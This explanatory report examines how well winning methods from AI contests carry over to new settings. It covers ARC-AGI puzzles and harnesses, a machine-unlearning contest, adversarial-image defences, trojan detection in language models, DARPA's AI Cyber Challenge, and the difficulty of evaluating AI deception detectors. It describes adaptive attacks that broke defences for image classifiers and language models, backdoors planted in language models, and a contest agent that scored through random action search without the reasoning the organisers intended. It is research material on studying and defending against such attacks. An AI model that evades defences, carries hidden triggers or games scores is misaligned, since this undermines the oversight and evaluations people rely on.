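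6. Restore the original weights and move on to the next puzzle.

Steps 2, 4 and 6 would work for any task that comes with a few solved examples. The other steps depend on facts about ARC. For example, rotating an ARC puzzle produces another valid puzzle with a consistent rule, but rotating a 6 turns it into a 9, and there is no obvious way to rotate a question in English.

A team at MIT led by Ekin Akyürek tested the general part, test-time training, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks in text. With ten solved examples of each task in its prompt, a language model answered 50.5% of the questions correctly. When it also trained on those examples, it answered 57.8% correctly, which removed about 15% of its errors. On ARC, the team found that test-time training raised accuracy up to sixfold. So the method transfers, but with a much smaller benefit. One likely reason is that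 a language model already knows a lot that helps with questions in English but has seen little that resembles an unfamiliar ARC rule.

Computer vision researchers had described test-time training several years before the ARC Prize. The contest results showed how much the method could help with puzzles, and entrants worked out how to create practice puzzles for the training and how to choose answers by voting.

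An entry called CompressARC does no training before it sees a puzzle. For each puzzle, it creates a new network with 76,000 parameters and trains it on that puzzle alone, which takes about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Chollet and colleagues report that it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. The 2020 winner solved about the same share of the private puzzles with its hand-written library.

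### Recursive models on Sudokus and mazes

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won the ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025. It has 7 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a modern language model's size, and solves 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. It makes up for its size by revising its answer many times. The network keeps the question *x*, its current answer *y*, and working notes *z*, which are numbers that only the network uses.

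1. Start with a first guess at *y* and initial notes *z*.
2. Improve the notes several times, using the question, the answer and the current notes: z ← f(x, y, z).
3. Use the notes to improve the answer: y ← f(y, z).
4. Go back to step 2, for up to 16 rounds.

The same small network *f* does both jobs. During training, the program compares *y* with the right answer after every round. The network therefore learns to improve a partly wrong answer, which is easier than getting everything right at once.

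TRM is a simplified version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which other researchers had released a few months earlier. Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper, *Less is More*, compares them on two tasks besides ARC:

| Test | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40% | 45% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5% | 8% |
| Very hard Sudokus | 55% | 87% |
| Large mazes | 75% | 85% |

TRM's lead over HRM is larger outside ARC than inside it, so by this measure it kept well over 100% of its gain. However, neither of the outside tasks, Sudoku and mazes, was held out. HRM's developers had already used both, and Jolicoeur-Martineau used Sudoku to choose between designs. The version that scored 87% on Sudoku had a different internal structure from the one for ARC, and it failed completely on mazes. Each task needs a new network trained from scratch, so only the method transfers. Both tasks are also grid puzzles that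 ordinary programs have solved perfectly for decades.

There is also some doubt about which part of the method matters. ARC Prize tested HRM's components in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). HRM's main claimed advantage was a pair of networks, one slow and one fast, loosely modelled on the brain. When the organisers replaced the pair with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about 5 points of the original. Repeatedly refining the answer improved the score much more than the paired networks did.

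The organisers then trained HRM solely on the example pairs from the test puzzles. Its score fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of its ability therefore came from training on those examples, which makes it largely another form of test-time training. HRM also can't attempt a puzzle whose examples were not in its training data.

Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* raises a similar doubt about TRM. Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch at test time, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored within a point of TRM on ARC-AGI-1 and got 7% on ARC-AGI-2. If a plain transformer can do this, TRM's score on ARC is weak evidence that recursion is a better way to reason. The Sudoku results are stronger evidence because TRM's gain over HRM was so large.

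### AlexNot and equation-finding

AlexNot is a symbolic program with no neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe it as a search for the program that best compresses a puzzle. In general, methods of this type look for the program *p* with the lowest total

cost = length of *p* + length of the corrections needed where *p* is wrong

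The true rule is usually a short program that needs no corrections. A program that stores every answer also needs none but is very long, and a short program that gets half the cells wrong needs many. AlexNot improves its candidate programs by an evolutionary search guided by pattern-matchers for features such as objects and symmetry, so it avoids much of the blind search that limited the 2020 winner.

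AlexNot, a symbolic search, scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Combined with NVARC's 2025 entry, a neural network, it scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. NVARC's winning score of 24.03% came from a different set of hidden puzzles, so the 7.5-point difference is only a rough estimate of what AlexNot added. Combining the two should still help, because they probably fail on different puzzles.

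Case and Danger also made a variant, AlexNot-ODE, that looks for differential equations, which describe how fast something changes. It rediscovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business using a few noisy measurements over time. Going from ARC to finding equations is a bigger change of task than going from ARC to Sudoku, and the outputs are equations that scientists use. The evidence is still limited because the equations were already known and the developers adapted the program for the new task. Other programs have searched for equations this way for decades, so a useful test would be whether AlexNot-ODE beats them.

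### Why StochasticGoose stopped working

In the summer of 2025 the organisers ran a 30-day trial contest for ARC-AGI-3, with three public games and three hidden ones. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells but isn't told the goal. The player can press a few keys or click on any cell, so there are more than 4,000 possible actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the winner, StochasticGoose, completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%.

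StochasticGoose did almost no reasoning. A small convolutional network learned which actions changed the picture, and the program tried those actions at random until it finished a level. It used about 256,000 actions in total. An entry built around a language model used about 12,000 but finished only five levels. Dries Smit, who wrote StochasticGoose in two weeks, says in Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026) that he aimed to see whether a program could score well without doing what the organisers wanted.

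The organisers then changed the games. They made them harder, and a timer bar now moved after every action, even a useless one. The picture therefore always changed, and StochasticGoose lost the signal it had relied on. They also made the score harsher:

level score = min(1.15, (h ÷ a)²)

Here *h* is the number of actions that a fairly typical successful person needed and *a* is the number the agent used. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero.

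The trial had already used hidden games and measured efficiency, so the show's episode notes aren't quite right that StochasticGoose collapsed once the organisers added these features. The main change to the scoring was to square the efficiency score. An agent that takes eight times as many actions as a person would get 12.5% without the square and 1.6% with it.

This kind of search clearly failed to transfer, even to new games in the same format. But the organisers had redesigned the games partly to defeat it, much as people who make deepfakes can adapt to a detector. A small part of the idea survives in the entry that came second in a June 2026 round, which stops clicking on a type of object when doing so never changes anything.

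### What the later ARC-AGI-3 entries rely on

Tufa Labs, where Smit works, won that June round with a very different entry called The Duck. Contest entries run offline on a single graphics processor and have nine hours for all the games, so The Duck uses a fairly small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to ARC Prize, which described the leading June entries, it plays by writing code:

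1. The harness stores the state of the game in Python variables. The model can look at the board as a picture, as a grid of characters, or one region at a time.
2. The model thinks about what it sees, then writes and runs some Python. It can, for instance, write a simplified copy of the game and search that copy for a route to the goal.
3. It takes an action, sees the result and repeats the process.
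4. When the conversation gets too long, the harness deletes the oldest messages but keeps the instructions and the recent history.

Very little of this is specific to ARC. Tufa's team reported that its hand-built tools made the model play worse, and that its gains came from better base models and giving the model images. The third-placed entry's developer had also built a system for generating several possible actions and choosing between them, but the entry's best run had all of this switched off.

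These are entrants' own reports from the middle of the contest, and Tufa's winning entry in December may have differed from The Duck. They are still useful evidence, because entrants had a strong incentive to keep hand-made tools if the tools raised their scores. In the original ARC contest, nearly all of the winner's ability came from its hand-written library.

Tufa's final score of 72.56% depends on both the levels completed and the number of actions used, so it is not the percentage of puzzles solved. An agent could get this score by finishing every level with about 17% more actions than the human baseline, or by matching the baseline on most levels and failing the rest. Random search could not have come close to this score either way.

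Not all small models perform this well. The entry described in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) scored 16.53 on hidden games under the same limits. The paper argues that the main obstacle is seeing what is on the grid, not planning, which fits Tufa's report that pictures helped. The organisers disagree, noting that a commercial model with the right harness had solved some games almost perfectly from the same grids of numbers.

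### How much do harnesses help commercial models?

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5%. The organisers gave the models no special harness because they wanted to measure the models, not the ingenuity of the people who build software around them.

The organisers supported this decision with tests of a harness from Duke University, which records everything that has happened and lets the model search the record with Python. The Duke researchers had built it using three public games. The organisers then tested it on the other games in the public set, which the researchers did not yet have. On a version of the game TR87, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on the game BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it. The organisers conclude that success on familiar games does not carry over to new ones. However, TR87 was apparently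 not one of the three games used to build the harness, so the harness seems to have transferred to some new games and not others.

Scores on the games became much weaker evidence of general reasoning once the games were public, because developers could then study them as much as they liked. In March, the start-up Symbolica (2026) reached 36.08% on them with a harness in which one model delegates work to others. By July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed several harnesses at 99% or 100%. The organisers also released a program that scores 100% by replaying people's moves.

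A different kind of harness has had a large effect on the hidden games. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. The table shows scores from September and December 2026:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
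|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

Task-specific engineering probably contributed little to these gains, because keeping earlier reasoning is useful in any long task. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says both features were existing settings in the company's developer interface. The adapter also made the test cheaper, because a model that remembers its reasoning doesn't have to work everything out again. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a cost of about $19,000 for the 99.9% run with the adapter and $26,000 for the 62.7% run without it.

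On ARC-AGI-2, a harness from the company Poetiq made Gemini 3 Pro propose, check and revise solutions. This raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5, so the harness transferred between models. However, Chollet and colleagues say that the harnesses of this kind they had seen were specific to one type of task.

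In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested more directly whether a harness can be general by running the same agent, with the same code and prompts, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of labyrinth games called AGI Maze, and Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks. Rodionov added an instruction for the agent to stop and report when it was stuck, and a script that then restated the goal and prompted it to continue. Together, these raised the average ARC score by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and settings. They also helped in seven of eight comparisons on AGI Maze but made no consistent difference on Terminal-Bench.

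An agent that Rodionov had designed for ARC still did better on ARC than the general agent. Its extra instructions contained only procedures, such as when to restart a level, and no facts about the games. The general agent already had the restart rule in its task description, but when a script applied the rule automatically, it closed 34% to 60% of the gap. So part of the benefit of a specialised harness came from making the model reliably follow instructions it already had. Rodionov notes that the better versions also used more computation, which may explain some of the gain.

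Other developers are starting to run tests like this. *VISTA* (2026) tests a harness on two other collections of games, and *Schema* (2026) tests one on two other benchmarks. In *Continual Harness*, Karten instead started with Pokémon games and then moved to ARC-AGI-3.

### Did the laboratories learn from the contest?

The clearest transfer is from the laboratories to the contest. The top three entries in the June round all ran on open models from large companies, and two of them started from a template that the organisers had built around an OpenAI model. The entries improved when better models came out. Much of the recent improvement in the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize also came from better general models.

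The evidence that ARC has influenced work outside the contest mostly shows that companies are paying attention to it. ARC Prize said in 2024 that at least seven well-funded start-ups had changed their priorities to work on ARC, and that several large companies had begun internal projects. In 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC scores when they released models. A laboratory working on ARC may develop a general method, or it may just train on many ARC puzzles, as Gemini's use of the right colours suggests.

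The organisers make a stronger claim about refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly checks and improves its own answer. They say the contest "catalyzed" several open-source versions (ARC Prize, 2025). That may be true, but commercial models were already correcting themselves in long chains of reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best ideas from independent harnesses will end up inside commercial models. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The technique began as outside research and led to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. This shows that outside ideas can reach commercial models, but this one did not come from an ARC contest.

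Ideas have spread most visibly between entrants, who must publish their code to collect a prize. NVARC built on the ARChitects' entry, and Case and Danger combined the AlexNot and NVARC entries. The Duck works much like the Duke harness, which Smit names as one of its two inspirations. The Duke harness came from a research project sponsored by the organisers and was designed for large commercial models. Tufa showed that a similar approach could work with a small model on hidden games. In December, Alexis Fox, one of the Duke researchers, won first place in the paper track with colleagues for giving a model its complete history and letting it search that history with code.

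## How have winning methods for AI safety problems fared after their contests?

The record is mixed. Systems built to find and repair software flaws have found new ones in real programs since their contest ended. Several methods from a 2023 contest on machine unlearning work on other image datasets, though the winner is not the best of them. Detectors of hidden backdoors often did poorly on models from other rounds of the same programme, and the winning defence against altered images failed completely within months. (BASALT also had a safety aim, but its winners relied on scripts for Minecraft, and prizes for proposals or datasets leave no winning method to retest.)

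### The 2023 unlearning contest

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its data. A company may need to do this when users ask it to delete their data, or when it discovers that some of the data are wrong or harmful. Retraining from scratch without the data is certain to work, but it takes a lot of compute for a large model. Most unlearning methods change the existing model instead, which is faster, but it is hard to tell how much the data still influence the model afterwards.

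The contest ran on Kaggle from September to November 2023 and drew 1,121 teams. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the task. A network had learned to sort photographs of faces into ten age groups. Some of the people in the photographs, who accounted for about 2% of the training data, then wanted their data removed. Entrants had to write a program that removed the influence of these photographs, kept the network accurate, and took no more than about a fifth of the time retraining would take. They never saw the photographs or the networks, and the organisers kept some details of the scoring secret so that nobody could tailor an entry to them.

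### How the organisers measured forgetting

The aim of unlearning is a network that nobody can tell apart from one retrained without the deleted photographs. A retrained network can often still predict the age of a person in a deleted photograph from what it learned from other people. When the organisers retrained the network without the deleted photographs, it still got 85.6% of them right, so errors on those photographs are a poor measure of forgetting.

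Training involves chance, so retraining twice gives two slightly different networks. The organisers dealt with this by comparing large groups of networks:

1. Retrain 512 networks from scratch without the deleted photographs.
2. Run the entry 512 times on the original network, which gives 512 unlearned networks.
3. Show one deleted photograph to all 1,024 networks, and record how confident each is in the right age group.
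4. Try many simple rules for telling the two groups apart, such as "any network above a certain confidence is an unlearned one", and keep the rule that works best.
5. Turn that rule's error rates into a number, ε, which is near 0 if the groups look the same and grows as they become easier to separate.
6. Give the entry points for the photograph, halving them for every 0.5 that ε rises, and average the points over all the deleted photographs.

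The formula for ε is

ε = max[ln((1 − δ − a) ÷ b), ln((1 − δ − b) ÷ a)]

Here *a* is the share of unlearned networks that the rule misclassifies as retrained, *b* is the share of retrained networks that it misclassifies as unlearned, and δ is a small constant. If the best rule is wrong 40% of the time for both kinds of network, ε is about 0.4 and the entry gets full points. If both error rates are 10%, ε is about 2.2 and the entry gets a sixteenth of full points.

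The organisers then multiplied the average by two ratios of the unlearned network's accuracy to the retrained network's, one for the photographs not marked for forgetting and one for new photographs. An entry with 90% of the retrained network's accuracy on both sets would keep 81% of its forgetting score.

The organisers started all 512 runs from the same original network to save computation. Triantafillou and colleagues later repeated the scoring with many starting networks and found that the shortcut had understated the winner's forgetting score, so it doesn't explain the win. The final ranking used a new random selection of people to forget, drawn from the same collection of faces, so it tested only the weakest kind of transfer.

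### How the leading entries worked

Most of the leading entries first damaged the network to erase what it had learned, then repaired it by training on the kept data. They differed mainly in how they damaged it. The winner, Fanchuan, first trained the network to give every age group the same probability on the deleted photographs. It then repeatedly pushed the network's outputs for deleted and kept photographs apart, repairing the network after each push.

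The runner-up, Kookmin, reset 30% of the weights in the network's convolutional layers. It chose the weights that would change least if the network were adjusted to do better on the kept photographs and worse on the deleted ones. Sebastian, in fourth place, reset the smallest 99% of the weights and rebuilt the network's accuracy from the remaining 1%. The fifth-place entry transposed the convolutional filters, swapping their rows and columns, before the repair. The organisers' baseline, called fine-tuning, did only the repair and relied on the network gradually forgetting the photographs it was no longer trained on.

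On the contest's own photographs, several of the top entries beat five methods from published research. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the entrants, who had developed their methods to raise the score used in it. To compensate, the organisers used the same score to choose the published methods' settings, but they tried at most 27 combinations for each method.

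### Did the unlearning methods work on new data?

The organisers themselves tested contest entries on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters from many people. They cut it to the size of the contest dataset and split it in a similar way to give the entrants' settings the best chance of working, but only some of the entries beat the published methods. The entry Sebastian did by far the best, using its original settings. The organisers tried 27 combinations of settings for the winner and found none that worked well. They had to remove a correction from the third-placed entry, Seif, because it was hard-coded for the contest's ten age groups and FEMNIST has 62 classes. The organisers caution that a method that did badly here might do well after more tuning.

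Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Unlearn*, did much more tuning. They compared 18 methods, including the top seven from the contest, on nine combinations of dataset and network. They used five image datasets and two kinds of network, the kind used in the contest and a small transformer, but tested only one kind on the fifth dataset. For each method they tried 300 settings per combination, then tested the best setting on ten networks trained from different starting points.

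They measured how closely an unlearned network's accuracy matched a retrained network's, and how well an attack could tell deleted images from images the network had never seen. On each measure, they sorted the methods into a best, a middle and a worst group. The table shows how many times out of nine each method was in the best group:

| Method | Contest place | How it erases | Matches retrained accuracy | Resists the attack |
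|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanchuan | 1 | Pushes outputs on deleted images | 6 | 5 |
| Kookmin | 2 | Resets selected weights | 8 | 9 |
| Seif | 3 | Adds noise to weights | 7 | 7 |
| Sebastian | 4 | Resets the smallest weights | 7 | 6 |
| Transposed filters | 5 | Swaps rows and columns | 7 | 9 |
| Amnesiacs | 6 | Resets the first and last layers | 7 | 7 |
| Sun | 7 | Resets the last layer, adds noise | 2 | 7 |
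| Fine-tuning | Baseline | No separate erasing step | 8 | 6 |

As a group, the seven contest entries transferred well. On average, each was in the best group 6.3 times for accuracy and 7.1 times for resisting the attack, compared with 2.5 and 2.8 for the eight recently published methods in the study. But the contest winner was the weakest of the seven at resisting the attack, and Cadet and colleagues call it less reliable across datasets and types of network.

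The contest entries did less well against fine-tuning. None matched the retrained accuracy more often than fine-tuning did, though five of the seven resisted the attack more often. In the contest, fine-tuning was a single pass over the data with fixed settings, but here it got the same 300 trials as every other method. Some of the entries' original lead over fine-tuning therefore probably came from a poorly tuned baseline, as with many of the published gains over the optimiser AdamW.

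Counting how often a method places in the best group also hides some large failures. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, a retrained network of the type used in the contest classified 55% of new images correctly. Kookmin's method reached only 38%. Fanchuan's reached 55%, but the attack was right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning reached 54% and held the attack to 50%, so it was a better choice on this dataset than either of the contest's top two methods.

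A method that withstands one attack may also fail against another. Cadet and colleagues tested the leading methods with a stronger attack, which analyzes each image separately across many networks, and found that Kookmin's method and the transposed filters held up. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) points out that some unlearning methods are designed to do well on common scores, including such attacks, and argues for requiring the unlearned model to be indistinguishable from a retrained one. The contest's scoring partly tested for this, but it used only one number per photograph.

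Transfer matters especially for unlearning because checking a method takes so much computation. The contest's score required 512 retrained networks, and a company that could afford to retrain even once would not need to unlearn. Unlearning therefore saves a company money only if it relies on a method that nobody has checked on its data. Both studies also tested only image classifiers. Developers of language models may want to remove a whole area of knowledge, such as how to make weapons, and a method's success at forgetting individual photographs is weak evidence that it could remove knowledge of that kind.

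### The winning defence against altered images

A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mistake one animal for another. In 2017, researchers at Google organised a contest on this problem at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). Some teams submitted programs that altered images to fool classifiers, others submitted classifiers meant to withstand these attacks, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence.

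The winning defence, from Tsinghua University, classified about 95% of the altered images correctly. It put a denoiser, a network that cleans up the picture, in front of an ordinary classifier. Training a denoiser to restore the original pixels leaves small errors, which can grow as they pass through the classifier's layers. The Tsinghua team instead trained theirs so that the classifier's later layers responded to the cleaned picture as they would to the original. The team reported that the denoiser also worked on kinds of object it had not been trained on and with classifiers other than the one used in training, so it passed the usual tests of transfer.

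In April 2018, Anish Athalye and Nicholas Carlini reduced the winning defence's accuracy to 0% with an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence. They treated the denoiser and the classifier as a single network and looked for changes that would fool the combination. The contest's attackers could not do this because they did not have the defenders' programs, so they mostly aimed at well-known public classifiers. The defence's score of 95% therefore measured its accuracy against attacks designed mostly for other classifiers.

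Averaging over rival attacks also hides the worst case. A defence that stops 99 of 100 attacks would score very well in a contest, but it gives little protection against someone who can find the one that works and use it every time.

The runner-up, which resized and padded each picture at random, failed in the same way. Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner examined it along with eight other recent defences in 2018. They found that seven of the nine worked mainly by making a successful attack harder to find, and they broke six of these completely and one partly. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered images made to fool it, held up about as well as its developers had said.

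Adversarial training is still the main practical defence for images, but far from a full solution. By 2024, the best classifiers trained this way correctly labelled about 74% of images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, after a strong set of attacks had altered them. In October 2025, Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of 12 defences for language models. Most of these defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

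Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the same "cat-and-mouse" pattern in defences against hidden backdoors. They recommend more work on methods with mathematical guarantees. One such method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. This makes it possible to show that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the result. The guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only if they make changes of that kind and size.

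### Detectors of hidden backdoors

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign or an unusual word. An attacker could plant one by tampering with public training data or with a model that others download. The model behaves normally in ordinary tests, so finding a backdoor requires a special detector.

The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at NeurIPS in 2022 and 2023, began with image classifiers and moved on to language models. In the 2023 detection task, the organisers told entrants which harmful outputs they had planted, and entrants had to find the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan et al., 2024) reports that the best entries recovered the planted triggers with a score of about 0.16 out of 1, roughly what random sampling of similar sentences would give. Entrants found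 it much easier to produce other inputs that caused the harmful outputs. Such inputs can show that a model is vulnerable, but not whether anyone planted a backdoor or what the real trigger is.

TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, gives better evidence on transfer because it had many rounds. It started in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026. In each detection round, the organisers ran teams' detectors on hidden models, some clean and some with backdoors. Most of the successful detectors took one of two approaches. Some looked for unusual statistics in a model's weights, which is fast but works less well on large models. Others worked backwards from the model to reconstruct a possible trigger, which takes much more computing but was arguably the more successful approach.

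The organisers tested the detectors from each of three rounds on image classifiers, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on the models from the other two. Several that did well in their own round did poorly in the others. For example, one team's detector from the second of these rounds did well on that round's models and badly on both other sets. Another team improved with experience, and its detectors from the last of these rounds also did well on models from the first and reasonably well on those from the second. That team had already seen the earlier rounds, so this shows that it could cover several known kinds of model with one detector, but not that the detector would work on a new kind.

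These were all image classifiers, so the test was fairly easy. The organisers couldn't run the detectors on most other rounds, because each worked only for a particular task and type of data. Reese and colleagues say that the general approach often carried over from images to language, but that teams had to do significant work to adapt it. They also found that many detectors still worked when the network design changed, but were extremely sensitive to details such as how long a model had trained.

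Two later tests used backdoors that work only some of the time. An attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly could still use them, and they may leave fainter traces. On models that answer questions about a text, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Results were much less consistent on larger language models. Four teams had scored 1 in the original round, but the worst of their detectors did little better than guessing on the models with weaker backdoors. There were only 12 such models, so the exact scores are uncertain, but a perfect score in the original round clearly did not guarantee a good score on weaker backdoors.

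Some clean models also learn shortcuts that look like backdoors, such as linking cows with grass, and these cause false alarms. Reese and colleagues think detecting backdoors in today's large language models is still an unsolved problem. The by-products seem to have lasted best, including the collections of clean and tampered models that researchers elsewhere have used to develop new methods.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

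The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, asked teams to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final, in which seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours. The organisers planted 63 flaws in widely used programs written in C and Java, including the network tool Wireshark. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data.

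A system could earn up to 2 points for an input that proved a flaw existed and up to 6 for a patch that repaired it. It earned less if it was slow or often wrong. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Team Atlanta combined many methods, including eight different patching agents, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the score gap to reliability. The second- and third-place systems largely stopped scoring partway through, possibly because Wireshark filled their disks.

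To measure how much the systems added, Zhang and colleagues tested simpler methods under ideal conditions. One was fuzzing, the standard way to find flaws, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it crash. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The finalists together found 22 that fuzzing missed, many of which required an input in a complicated format or a chain of reasoning about the code. Zhang and colleagues credit these additional finds mainly to language models.

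Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, repaired 33 flaws, and a simple patching agent taken from Team Atlanta's system repaired 31. The finalists repaired 16 that neither could, but the bigger difference was in quality. When experts checked patches that had passed all the automatic tests, they rejected 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the simple agent's. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash but changed what the program did, and others suppressed the symptom without fixing its cause. In the contest, about 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits's were wrong. These error rates are substantially lower, but a maintainer would still have to check every patch.

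The advanced techniques outperformed the simple ones by less than the ranking suggests. Zhang and colleagues think a system using only the simple techniques would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA (2024) reported one at the semifinal, in the database program SQLite3. Axios reported 18 at the final, and also reported that the systems found 77% of the 70 planted flaws and patched 61%. Across ten projects, Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 unplanted flaws, of which the systems had patched 12. Unplanted flaws are better evidence of transfer than planted ones because nobody could have designed them to suit the contest.

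Finalists in DARPA's contest had to release their systems as open source and got support for turning them into products, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper. Cybersecurity Dive reported that four of the seven systems came out on the day DARPA announced the winners in August 2025, with the others due within weeks. DARPA then set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software and worked with its maintainers. By the time this program ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

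This is the best evidence of practical use from any of the four cases, but it doesn't show independent adoption, because the teams that built the systems were running them and DARPA was paying up to $10,000 per project. The systems as released are hard for other people to use because they were made for large clusters of rented computers and budgets of hundreds of dollars per task. Many maintainers need something cheap that runs on one machine. Zhang and colleagues describe a project, OSS-CRS, that has begun to adapt the systems.

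### Which kinds of safety method kept their gains?

The methods did best where nobody was working against them. A flaw in Wireshark doesn't change when a new system looks for it, so a system that could find flaws in the contest could go on finding similar ones. An attacker, however, can study a denoiser or a detector and change tactics. The unlearning methods are in between, because the deleted photographs don't change, but someone trying to learn whether a photograph was in the training data can keep inventing better attacks.

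Methods also fared better when users could check each result. An input that crashes a program proves that something is wrong, whichever system found it, so maintainers can benefit even from a system that often fails. A false report wastes their time, but a missed flaw leaves them no worse off than before. Someone relying on a backdoor detector can't easily check an all-clear, and has to trust that the detector's accuracy in the contest applies to a new model. The patches show the same difference within one contest, since it is much easier to confirm that a patch stops a crash than that it repairs the flaw correctly.

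Winning methods probably also fare better after a contest that resembles the real job. The AI Cyber Challenge used real programs and the testing tools their maintainers already had, so little had to change for later use. The unlearning contest was based on a realistic user request, but it used only one dataset and one type of network, and its ranking poorly predicted which method would work best elsewhere.

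As with the cancer-grading programs from PANDA, the size of the lasting gain depends on the baseline. The unlearning entries did very well on new data compared with most published methods. The best of them also protected better against attacks than well-tuned fine-tuning did, but they were not generally more accurate. The software systems clearly outperformed fuzzing and simple patching agents, but those comparisons used models from 2025, and a better general coding agent could reduce that advantage. The winning denoiser's gain disappeared under the adaptive attack.

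## When is a contest a good way to advance safety methods, and how should it be designed?

A contest suits a safety problem when the organisers can tell which entries worked. They mostly can with software flaws, as in the AI Cyber Challenge. With honesty, or good behaviour in untested situations, they have to score something easier to measure and hope it matches what they want. Good design limits the harm when it doesn't match, but some problems need other kinds of work before a contest.

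### The case for contests

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that contests are the most rigorous way to test generative AI. Their main concern is leakage, where a model has information about a test that it shouldn't have. They report that every major language model they tried knew the contents of standard Kaggle test sets in detail. They would treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a company's model.

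By that rule, nobody can fully trust a published benchmark. A contest avoids the problem because every team faces the new test at the same time, and the organisers can run the entries on machines with no internet connection.

The safest test uses data that doesn't exist until after the deadline. In the CAFA 5 contest, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet established. The organisers scored the predictions months later, using results that laboratories had published since the deadline. In the Konwinski Prize, for programs that fix software bugs, the organisers froze the entries for three months and then tested them on bugs reported during that time.

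Contest data can also contain leaks, which are unintended clues to the answers. In a contest on detecting alien radio signals, the organisers added artificial signals to real telescope recordings, but their code used less precise numbers for the artificial part. This left a tiny statistical difference that gave the signals away. Sculley and colleagues say that with thousands of teams, someone soon finds such a leak and the organisers can deal with it. A safety contest with a few dozen teams can rely on this less.

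Sculley and colleagues wrote the paper at Kaggle, so they have an interest in its conclusion. They also give little evidence that good scores carry over to real problems. Their main example is a contest to predict how quickly mRNA vaccines degrade, where entrants improved on the best existing predictions by 25% in four weeks and the methods also worked on much longer molecules. But their argument about leakage is convincing without that evidence.

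However, a fresh test only ensures that nobody has seen the answers. Organizers of a protein contest can wait for laboratories to eventually find out what a protein does, but waiting a few months won't reveal whether a model was lying.

### What happens when the score is a stand-in?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why there is no trusted score for catching deception. To test a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and three things make the labels doubtful:

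- The behaviour may be a reflex. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, but it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.
- A model told to play a dishonest character may just be following instructions in a story.
- A prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes, so that its false answer is sincere.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the design of better tests the main bottleneck in this research. They think workarounds, such as reading a model's written reasoning or training models to deceive, are useful but not enough alone.

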